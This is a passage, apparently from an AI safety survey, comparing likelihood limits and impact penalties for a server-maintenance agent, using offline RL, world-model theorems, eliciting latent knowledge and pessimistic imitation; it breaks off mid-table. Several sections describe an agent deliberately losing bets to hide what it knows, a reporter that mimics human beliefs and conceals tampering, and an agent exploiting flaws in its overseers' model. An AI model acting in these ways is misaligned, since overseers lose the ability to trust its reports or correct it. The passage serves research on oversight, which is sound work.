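A fairer test reversed much of MOPO's advantage. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier papers had often tuned their methods by repeatedly testing them in the target environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. It gave ten methods the same limited number of trials on nine datasets. On every dataset that did not involve walking or running robots, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower and failed to beat plain imitation. The strongest methods were ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC,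 and IQL, which imitates the recorded actions that seem to have turned out well.

The hidden tuning matters for safety as well as fairness, because designers can let a simulated robot fall over many times while they look for a good penalty weight, but they can't let an AI fail repeatedly on a company's server.

The weakness came partly from how the agents learned from the world model. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's world model with ReBRAC's learning method, the result beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the learned world model with the true dynamics made MOPO and similar methods collapse on most tasks.

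These methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state, to keep errors from accumulating. Some states therefore appear only at the end of a simulation. The agent uses estimates of their value but never simulates what follows, so overestimates go uncorrected and the agent learns to seek out those states. The uncertainty penalty had been masking this fault. When the true dynamics replace the learned model, there is no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and the agent pursues the overestimated states. A low score for a model-based method therefore doesn't show that its world model was inaccurate, and a more accurate world model can make a badly designed agent perform worse.

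Other recent comparisons are also mixed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that its world-model method does best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a method based on recorded behavior consistently beats LOMPO, a world-model method, on tasks where the agent sees only images.

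None of these tests changes the laws between training and use. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest, by adding noise to the simulator used to test the agents. With data from random behavior, three world-model methods averaged between 25 and 31 points across three robots. CQL, which has no world model and lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data, averaged 10. COMBO averaged only 5 despite having a world model. These results come from three training runs per method, and noise is a mild change compared with a new law.

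Offline learning is also an imperfect analogy for the two kinds of caution. MOPO penalizes uncertainty about the world, while an impact penalty penalizes changes to it. MOPO would therefore not penalize an agent that is certain it will break a service. The comparison shows when learned world models and recorded behavior help an agent earn reward, but it supports only indirect conclusions about preventing harm.

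### Scoring each dependency under each shift

The ratings below use the three meanings of graceful failure: how gradually protection weakens, whether errors lead to refusal or to harm, and how easily someone can notice the errors. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence and examples above, since no experiment has measured all of these cases.

| Shift and criterion | Likelihood limit | Impact penalty |
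| --- | --- | --- |
| New situation: gradual weakening | Poor: depends on how the model spreads its guesses | Fair: gradual if the model has learned mechanisms, sudden if it relies on correlations |
| New situation: direction of error | Fair: a threshold often refuses, but a quantilizer never does | Poor: a missed dependency permits harm |
| New situation: noticing errors | Poor: nobody has a record of what people do there | Good: an administrator can inspect the server |
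| Changed laws: gradual weakening | Poor: old habits remain allowed however harmful they become | Fair: predictions about unchanged mechanisms can still be right |
| Changed laws: direction of error | Poor: familiar commands pass and new repairs may not | Fair: errors can go either way |
| Changed laws: noticing errors | Poor: the estimates stay the same until people change their habits | Fair: results stop matching predictions, but only after the agent acts |
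| Familiar action, new effect: gradual weakening | Poor: there is no protection to begin with | Fair: a small predicted risk is enough, but a missing fact removes all protection |
| Familiar action, new effect: direction of error | Poor: the agent does the harm | Fair: the agent avoids the harm unless its model lacks the relevant fact |
| Familiar action, new effect: noticing errors | Poor: the probability is correct, so checking it reveals nothing | Fair: an administrator can look up what needs the logs |

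The impact penalty rates higher in eight of the nine rows, but the rows don't deserve equal weight. The likelihood limit's advantage is that it errs toward refusing in new situations, which an agent working on many servers will meet far more often than changed laws. If a mistake would be irreversible, an agent that often refuses for bad reasons may be preferable to one that usually predicts correctly but occasionally misses a dependency. However, only thresholds have this advantage, and most likelihood limits in use are KL penalties, which don't refuse.

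The impact penalty's ratings also depend on the world model having learned at least some of the relevant mechanisms. The taxi and D4RL results suggest that a model trained only on the logs of careful administrators could fail as soon as the agent does something those administrators would not have done. Designers could reduce this risk by running unusual commands on disposable copies of servers and adding the results to the training data.

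## When the agent predicts better than its overseers

Tests on disposable copies help only if someone can recognize harm in the results, which is harder when the agent foresees consequences that its overseers miss. The estimate that limits such an agent can come from a density model of human behavior, the agent's own world model, or a weaker world model that the overseers control.

### Useful plans that people would rarely think of

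A likelihood limit seems well suited to plans that overseers can't follow. A density model can assign a probability to a list of commands even if nobody understands what the commands would do together.

However, people rarely come up with the plans that make a more capable agent worth using. Suppose option E for the full disk is to rearrange the server's storage, which frees 300 GB and breaks nothing. Administrators would think of it once in a trillion clean-ups. As before, they choose option C, deleting the shared directory to free 200 GB, once in a billion. The table shows what a quantilizer with exact probabilities does if E and C are the two best-scoring plans.

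| q | Chance of E (useful) | Chance of C (harmful) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10% | 90% |
| 10⁻¹² | 100% | 0% |

As designers loosen the limit, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the harmful plan long before it is likely to choose the useful one. At q = 10⁻¹² it picks E, but only because E has the highest score. Taylor's bound would then allow a trillion times the administrators' expected harm.

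The other rules have the same problem. A probability threshold low enough to allow E also allows C. A KL cap of about 13.1 nats, which lets the agent choose E half the time, would let it choose C about 66% of the time.

These probabilities are invented, but their order is plausible because finding E takes more skill than most administrators have, while deleting a directory takes one command. The problem is smaller for an agent only slightly better than its overseers, since some people would think of its best plans too. Designers could make E more probable by using a more capable system as the base policy, but they would first need a reason to trust that system.

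A more accurate density model would not help here, because E's exact probability would still be one in a trillion. This is true even if the agent itself predicts people better than any earlier model and overseers can compare its predictions with what people do.

### Unprecedented plans made of ordinary steps

Ordinary commands can do damage in combination, which is a weakness of judging each command separately. Overseers might prefer that approach because even a brilliant plan for a server consists mostly of commands people use every day.

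Suppose a server holds a working copy of a project and one backup. In 10% of clean-ups, administrators delete the working copy of a project that has a backup. In another 10%, they delete the backup of a project whose working copy is no longer on the server. Each deletion is sensible on its own, but an agent that makes both destroys the project. Administrators make both only once in a billion clean-ups, because someone who has just deleted the working copy knows why the backup matters.

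| | Exact probabilities, given the full history | Density model that sees only the server's current state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the working copy | 10% | 10% |
| Then delete the backup | 10⁻⁸ | 10% |
| KL divergence from always doing both | 20.7 nats | 4.6 nats |

A model without the history treats the project like one that left the server years ago. A threshold of one in a thousand per command therefore allows both deletions, and so does a cap of six nats on the whole plan.

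A model with the full history could catch this pair, but it would also assign very low probabilities to harmless plans. A plan of 30 commands, each with a probability of 10%, has a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, so it almost certainly appears in no log. An agent that always carried out this plan would need a KL budget of about 69 nats. With exact probabilities, the same budget would be enough for an agent to destroy three projects.

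Long, deliberate plans therefore need a large budget even if they are harmless, while a harmful plan may need only two commands. Designers have a reason to raise the budget for an agent that can coordinate many commands, but the overseers may be unable to tell how the agent is using it.

### What a capable agent must have learned

An impact penalty could allow E and block C if someone correctly predicted the effects of both, and the agent may be best placed to do so. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

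The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully and whose laws never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

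|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. The agent might have to choose between making a command succeed in at most 30 of its next 100 uses or in more than 30. A competent agent aims for the more likely result, so varying the number 30 reveals roughly how often the command succeeds. The method doesn't require access to the agent's internals.

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. The next table gives the largest error the theorem allows, in percentage points, for an agent with a 10% failure rate.

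| True probability of an outcome | Goals of up to 101 subgoals | Goals of up to 10,001 subgoals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| 0.001% | 0.047 | 0.0047 |

For the rarest outcome, the error can be 47 times the true probability with the shorter goals and almost five times with the longer ones. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn such transitions at all. An impact penalty therefore also has the tail problem, though often in a milder form. An error of a few percentage points rarely matters for the shared directory, which the agent leaves alone at any predicted risk above 16%, but it would matter for a rare disaster thousands of times as bad.

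Richens and colleagues tested a version of their procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to just four target positions. The agents that performed better tended to contain more accurate world models.

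*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partly observed worlds. The extension requires a failure rate below one half and goals that refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't see.

### Harms that the theorem doesn't cover

An agent that pursues only immediate results may need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally even though an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. It has to pick the action that works best, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work. This matters because some designers might prefer short-sighted agents as a safety measure.

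Agents may also know little about effects that are irrelevant to their goals. The proof measures an outcome's probability using bets on that outcome, so a maintenance agent that handles every goal about disk space may never have needed to learn what makes billing fail. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind them. An agent whose tasks depend only on a monitoring screen therefore need not learn about damage that never appears there.

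The theorem assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage, such as losing the only copy of a directory. Capable agents may well predict such losses, but the theorem doesn't show that they must.

It also doesn't show that the agent can predict what happens after the laws change. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two quantities always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other, but an update could make them change separately.

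The procedure infers the agent's knowledge from its choices, so it relies on the agent trying to win the bets. An agent could hide what it had learned by deliberately losing some of them. A server also has too many states for anyone to test every transition, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

### Getting the agent's knowledge into the penalty

Even an agent with an accurate world model may not give its overseers accurate answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the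 camera shows a false picture.

To predict that picture, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report such facts when people can't see them.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the prediction model's internal computations. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers and hope that it also answers honestly in difficult ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the prediction model has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Both give the same answers in simple cases, so training can't distinguish between them. When the camera falsely shows the diamond in place, the human simulator answers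 that it is safe.

Suppose administrators label 10,000 directories by whether any program still needs them. If all the labels are correct, both kinds of reporter score 100%. If the administrators wrongly label 50 directories as unused because they overlook programs that run once a month, the direct translator scores 99.5%, while a human simulator that has learned to make the same mistake still scores 100%. Training would then favor the human simulator.

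An impact penalty that relied on this reporter would be zero for a deletion that broke a program that runs monthly. Even if the agent's own model predicted the failure perfectly, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. The penalty would also favor plans whose harm people would not notice.

Attainable utility preservation partly avoids this problem because it uses the agent's own estimates, so nobody has to ask the agent what will happen. But designers have to define the auxiliary goals using something they can measure, such as the images in the SafeLife experiments. If the agent could earn the same measured reward by faking an image, its estimate of how much reward it could earn might not change when it damaged what the image was supposed to show.

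### How strong the impossibility result is

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own world model. An evaluator rewards the agent for giving the answer the evaluator considers most likely.

Two theorems apply to agents that act optimally under every change in the world's probabilities. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent will always learn to simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or a simulator. For example, an engineer training a program to label computer code as correct or faulty can label simple code perfectly, but those labels don't show whether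 the program should detect a subtle fault that the engineer would miss.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it gives no probability of dishonesty. It also covers only training methods that don't favor one agent over another that is equally capable. Neural networks tend to learn some solutions more readily than others, and a method that examines internal computations could favor honest agents. Friedl and colleagues mention using such methods to provide feedback.

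In another respect, the result may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. An agent might predict a server's behavior using concepts that match nothing an administrator would recognize. It would then be unclear what an honest answer about "the billing program" means.

### Experiments on asking models what they know

Current models often give informative answers about their beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then measures how much predictive power remains when only one stated probability is used. That one number accounts for over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones. This is encouraging for penalties that use stated probabilities, but the paper measures how well a model's answers agree with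 its other behavior. It does not test whether a model would report harm that its training had rewarded it for hiding.

Another approach avoids human mistakes by not using human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels can match or exceed training with them on a range of tasks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several prompting and probing methods under less favorable conditions. All did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Some also did worse with unbalanced data, and many were overconfident on questions with no factual answer.

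Unbalanced data would be a problem on a server, where nearly all commands are harmless. *Three Concrete Challenges* also warns that failures could go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have correct answers for comparison.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) kept the flawed feedback but described its flaws to the model. In one experiment, they trained a small model on politically biased articles, each with a description of the bias. In another, a small model judged whether answers to one-digit sums were correct, and was sometimes rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers. The researchers stated in each prompt how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the models a description of a new evaluator that was unbiased or strict.

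| Result | Before training | No descriptions | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

Correct descriptions recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that biased training had removed, although an AI model did the grading. They also cut agreement with wrong sums by more than half on average, but worked in only six of nine training runs. Both experiments are small, and people can easily check one-digit sums. The results show that a model can sometimes follow a better standard than the one used to train it, but not that it would do so on questions beyond human ability.

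Some researchers instead read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. In one demonstration, one of these readers revealed a secret word that the other model had learned to hint at but never say. The readers could also recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model, even though these did not appear in the text the model was processing.

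Such a reader is a learned model too, so it can fail in the same way as any other reporter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training on activations from secret-keeping models can leave a reader unable to detect particular concepts, rather than improving its detection of them. Researchers could discover this because they had chosen the secret words, but on a real server nobody would know which harm the reader had failed to report.

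Limited access is a further obstacle. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors can usually only send text to an unreleased model and read its replies. They would have to rely on the developer for any method that uses the model's activations.

### Relying on the overseers' weaker model

Overseers could avoid the reporting problem by computing the penalty with their own world model, which they can inspect and test, instead of relying on the agent's predictions. Overman and Bayati's penalty, which uses scores from several overseers, is similar. But the overseers' model may miss effects that a more capable agent can foresee.

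Suppose two 200 GB directories look abandoned, and the overseers' model predicts no harm from deleting either. Deleting the first is in fact harmless, but deleting the second stops the billing program, which writes 5 GB of logs a day. The agent can delete only one, and its score is the amount of free space after 30 days.

| Agent | Directory it deletes | Chance that billing fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
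| Foresees no more than the overseers' model | Either, at random | 50% |
| Foresees that billing will stop | The second, which leaves 150 GB more free | 100% |

The overseers' model is the same in both cases, with the same average accuracy, but it is less useful against the second agent because that agent deliberately chooses a plan the model gets wrong. Any agent that searches a faulty world model for high scores can exploit the model's errors by accident, but an agent with better foresight can also identify the errors that would benefit it.

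Better foresight makes the problem worse here because the harm raises the agent's score. The agent would be indifferent to the billing failure if it had no effect on free space, and a more capable agent would avoid the failure even without a penalty if it filled the disk with error messages. An effect is dangerous when it raises the agent's score and the overseers' model fails to predict it. For example, the agent's action might disable a program that competes for storage or reports how much is in use.

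More sensors would help the overseers catch some of these effects. Christiano and colleagues favor many independent sensors, but they expect that sufficiently sophisticated plans could defeat them all. Overseers could also reject every plan they don't understand. This would be safer, but it would also rule out option E, and Christiano and colleagues worry that developers would be tempted to use incomprehensible plans if those were very effective.

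### Accuracy and checking compared

The three sources of estimates respond differently as an agent becomes more capable.

| Source of the estimate | Accuracy as the agent improves | Can overseers check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density model of people | Unchanged for common actions, but the agent's best plans move further into the tail | Yes for common actions, rarely for improbable ones |
| Agent's own world model | Probably rises, with possible gaps for rare, permanent or unobserved effects | Only where they can verify the effects themselves, unless elicitation works |
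| Overseers' world model | Unchanged on average, but can fall for the plans the agent chooses | Yes, but they may not know what it leaves out |

Only the agent's own world model is likely to become more accurate as the agent improves, so an impact penalty has the better prospects if the overseers can get honest reports. If the reporter is a human simulator, the penalty is only about as good as the overseers' own judgment. That may be no worse than using their weaker model, but they could mistake the reports for the agent's superior knowledge and give the agent more freedom.

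Overseers can reduce this risk by treating reports of harm differently from reports of safety. If the agent reports that a particular program reads a directory on the first of each month, an administrator can confirm the warning by looking for that program, even if nobody would otherwise have thought to check. To confirm a report that nothing reads the directory, the administrator would have to examine every program that might.

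## Pessimistic estimates and combined limits

A person can usually confirm a warning more easily than an all-clear, so an agent could act on warnings before anyone confirms them. It can do this by using pessimistic estimates. For a likelihood limit, the agent uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the administrators assigns to an action. For an impact penalty, it uses the worst outcome that any plausible world model predicts.

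### The lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that considers many models of the person it imitates, the demonstrator. Each model starts with some weight, and models that predict the demonstrator well gain weight. The imitator ranks the models and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If M is the set it keeps, it chooses action a with probability

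β_min(a | s) = min over m in M of m(a | s).

These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. The imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with probability equal to the remainder, θ = 1 − Σₐ β_min(a | s).

Suppose two models of the administrators remain plausible.

| Action | First model | Second model | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete temporary files | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Delete old logs | 30% | 35% | 30% |
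| Empty the trash | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Delete the shared directory | 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 10⁻⁹ |

The imitator asks for help 15% of the time and chooses to delete the shared directory once in a billion decisions. An ordinary imitator that averaged the models and gave the second a weight of only 1% would delete it once in a thousand.

If the true model is in M, β_min never exceeds the true probability β, so all the imitator's errors are underestimates. The true model stays in M forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

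*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using this imitator as the base policy for a KL limit. For any policy π,

KL(π ‖ β_min) − KL(π ‖ β) = Σₐ π(a) ln[β(a)/β_min(a)] ≥ 0,

because no term in the sum is negative. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human. This closes the gap that lets an agent switch to reward maximization under a KL limit to an ordinary imitator.

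The limit can become too strict. Because the probabilities β_min add up to only 1 − θ, an agent that always has to act has a KL divergence of at least −ln(1 − θ) per decision. At θ = 15% that is 0.16 nats, so about 60 such decisions would reach a limit of 10 nats. The paper therefore recommends letting the agent refuse to act and ask a person for help if one is available. An agent that refuses with probability θ and otherwise follows the imitator has a KL divergence of zero.

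Pessimism corrects the estimate but doesn't change what a likelihood limit measures, so harmful actions can still be common and useful ones improbable.

### How often the imitator asks for help

If |A| is the number of available actions, the bound on asking is

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

If B is the right-hand side, the average probability of asking over T decisions is at most (B/T)^(1/3), which falls toward zero as T grows. The imitator may still never stop asking. For example, if it asked with probability 1/√t at decision t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million decisions and keep asking after that.

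The bound is also very loose. With five actions, a starting weight of 1% on the true model and α = 0.0001, B is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶. The bound then guarantees an average asking rate below 10% only after about 10¹⁹ decisions.

Real asking rates may be much lower than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency whose clients quit if their restaurant recommendations didn't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those. If all the models started with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The example was easy in an important way because the true model was in the set by design.

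On a single decision, the chance that either the imitator or the person it asks deletes the shared directory is at most (1 + θ)β. The factors of 1 + θ can multiply over many decisions. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of decisions, an event stays improbable under the imitator if it is improbable enough under the demonstrator. But the bound weakens as the number of decisions grows, until it guarantees nothing for a given event. It also improves slowly as the event gets rarer, only as a power of the logarithm of its rarity.

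### The worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same idea to world models. Their agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction ρ of the total weight, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximize over π: min over m in W of V_m(π),

where W is the set of models it keeps and V_m(π) is the reward that model m predicts for policy π.

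Their agent has no impact penalty, but designers could also base a penalty on the worst case. Suppose ten equally plausible models remain for the server with the full disk. Nine give a 1% chance that deleting the shared directory breaks a service, and one gives a 90% chance. The average is 9.9%, so with a penalty of 1,000 gigabytes per broken service, the deletion scores 200 − 99 = 101 and beats the unusual compression method, which scores 40. Under the worst model, the deletion scores 200 − 900 = −700, so a pessimistic agent compresses the archives.

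Cohen and Hutter's agent can also let a mentor (a person or trusted policy) pick its action. It defers when the mentor seems likely to earn substantially more than the agent would in its worst case, or when that worst case is zero.

The main guarantee is about events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and suppose a program of limited complexity could recognize it from the agent's history. With probability at least

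1 − (1 − ρ)/w_E,

the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action. Here w_E is the starting weight of a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. As long as the agent keeps it in W, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Designers don't have to define E or know that it is harmful.

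The attack on the ordinary imitator also relied on models that fit the past until a new event occurs. Those models gave the agent a policy it could exploit. A pessimistic agent always assumes the worst, so such a model stops it from causing the event.

This protection requires extreme pessimism. If w_E is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 99% guarantee requires ρ to be within about 10⁻³² of 1. At ρ = 95%, the theorem guarantees nothing unless w_E is above 5%.

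The guarantee also covers harmless events. If nobody has ever used the unusual compression method on this server, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor. The agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to choose the one with the higher reward more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers, but they don't show how long this takes.

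In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use pessimism as a check that could block any agent's actions. They compare it to a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the highest predicted chance of harm is at least as high as the true one. When some fit better than others, the check uses the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm.

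Suppose one theory predicts a 0.1% chance of harm and another predicts 30%. The check uses 30% if the second theory has a weight of 10%, but if its weight is only 0.1%, the check uses the first theory's estimate, which seriously underestimates the risk if the second theory is true. With enough independent observations from the same source, the true theory becomes dominant and the bound holds, but the basic theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

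### Human behavior is easier to cover, but the world is easier to inspect

These guarantees require the truth to be among the models considered. This is usually easier for an imitator, because it needs to model only which actions the demonstrator chooses, not their effects. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs correct models of both the mentor and the world, which for a company's server includes its users. A closed computer system may be an exception, because its file system follows rules that are already written as a program, while nobody can write down the rules an administrator follows.

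Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is not among those considered, more data favors the closest available ones. The closest theory overall could still be badly wrong about one rare harm. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider the assumption that the true model is included a main weakness of their results, along with the need to choose α without knowing that model's starting weight.

Asking for help also teaches an agent more about human behavior than about the effects of actions. When the imitator asks, the answer is direct evidence about the question on which its models disagree. When the other agent defers, a careful mentor leaves the shared directory alone, so the agent learns nothing about what deleting it would have done, and the most alarming model may remain plausible indefinitely. Designers can get around this by deleting the directory on a copy of the server, but there is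 no equivalent test for human behavior. Both agents need a mentor who is always available and who chooses safely even in unfamiliar situations.

Neither agent can be computed exactly with realistic sets of models, but the imitator's task is simpler. The imitator compares probabilities for one action at a time, while the other agent searches over whole policies in every plausible world. The check that Bengio and colleagues propose avoids that search but still requires a good approximation of the weights on all the theories.

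### A version that works with existing models

One shortcut is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* expresses reluctance to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the need for a correct model with the need for several safe ones. Their method uses k models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody has to know which. It draws an output y from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

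(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

After R rejections, the method gives no answer. The chance that it produces an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

Suppose two models assign a probability of one in a billion to deleting the shared directory, and a third assigns one in a thousand. Sampling an action from a model chosen at random would delete the directory about once in 3,000 decisions. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 would delete it at most once in 100 million decisions.

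In a small test, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling returned none of those pictures across 30 prompts. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and answered all of them with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The unsafe source was easy to detect because it assigned its own pictures a probability of one, while the other sources assigned them a probability near zero.

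The method returns an output only if the safe models give substantial probability to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts. The models would probably overlap more on short, standard shell commands.

### Limiting the states an agent reaches

The agents discussed so far rely on either a model of people or a model of the world. Designers can also compare the states an agent reaches with those that people reach. People often delete old logs, but the billing program on a company's servers is rarely broken. A limit on states could therefore penalize a deletion that breaks the billing program, even if a limit on actions would allow it.

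Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure this with the occupancy measure μ_π(s, a), which is how often policy π reaches state s and takes action a there, with later steps counting less. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 in the situations the base policy reaches. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

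Each gain is an improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_β − 1 over the situations the agent reaches.

Suppose r = 0.8 and an agent reaches only the tenth of the base policy's situations with the highest proxy scores, each ten times as often as the base policy does. Then χ² = 9, and the average proxy score has to rise by more than 1.8 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent is at most slightly worse than the base policy.

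Limits on actions can fail over long tasks because small differences add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
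| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The last two columns differ in both the divergence and what it covers. Extending the KL penalty from actions to states and actions also improved all four results, so the χ² formula doesn't explain the whole gain. A χ² penalty on states alone was less reliable and did worse than the action penalties in the traffic task. These figures use each method's best penalty weight, which designers could not identify without knowing the true reward.

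The penalty still depends on a learned estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the agent's situations from the base policy's and use its output to calculate the divergence. Continually training the network on new examples of the agent's behavior makes old errors harder to exploit. But if a state never appears in the base policy's data, the network can't distinguish a true probability of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁹. The agent also has to reach bad states during training before the penalty applies, so designers need a simulator or a world model.

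### Densities that look ahead

A familiar action can lead to a situation with no familiar way out. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this by rating each action according to the least familiar step that must follow it, even if the agent chooses as well as possible afterward. If P is the density of the training data, the rating is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of [−ln P(sₜ, aₜ)].

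Suppose two commands each have a probability of 5%. After the first, every way of continuing includes a step with a probability of 0.001%. After the second, the agent can always find a next step with a probability of at least 2%. A threshold of 1% applied only to the current step allows both commands. The same threshold applied to G allows only the second. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead isn't enough, because Kang and colleagues can construct a case for any number where the unavoidable low-probability step comes just after the last planned one.

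If G is exact and the world is deterministic, an agent that starts within the limit can stay within it forever. In practice, the agent learns G from a density model and recorded transitions, so the errors combine. If the density model's log probabilities are off by up to ε, the guaranteed log density falls by ε plus a second term proportional to the error in learning G and to e^ε/c, where c is the threshold. A density error of a factor of 10,000 therefore makes the second term 10,000 times as large.

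Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, which fell over under a loose threshold, reached its target under a moderate one and stood still under a strict one.

### Weighting the base policy by impact

If designers defined a quantilizer's base policy by an impact penalty alone, most of its probability would go to low-impact commands that do nothing useful. A combined version multiplies the human probability by a factor that shrinks with the predicted impact d(a):

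β_d(a) = β(a) · e^(−λd(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the original example, administrators choose option C, deleting the shared directory, 0.01% of the time and option D, deleting the unread logs, 30% of the time. Suppose each predicted service failure divides an action's weight by 1,000. The table shows what a quantilizer with q = 0.1 then does.

| Impact model | Chance of C | Chance of D |
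| --- | --- | --- |
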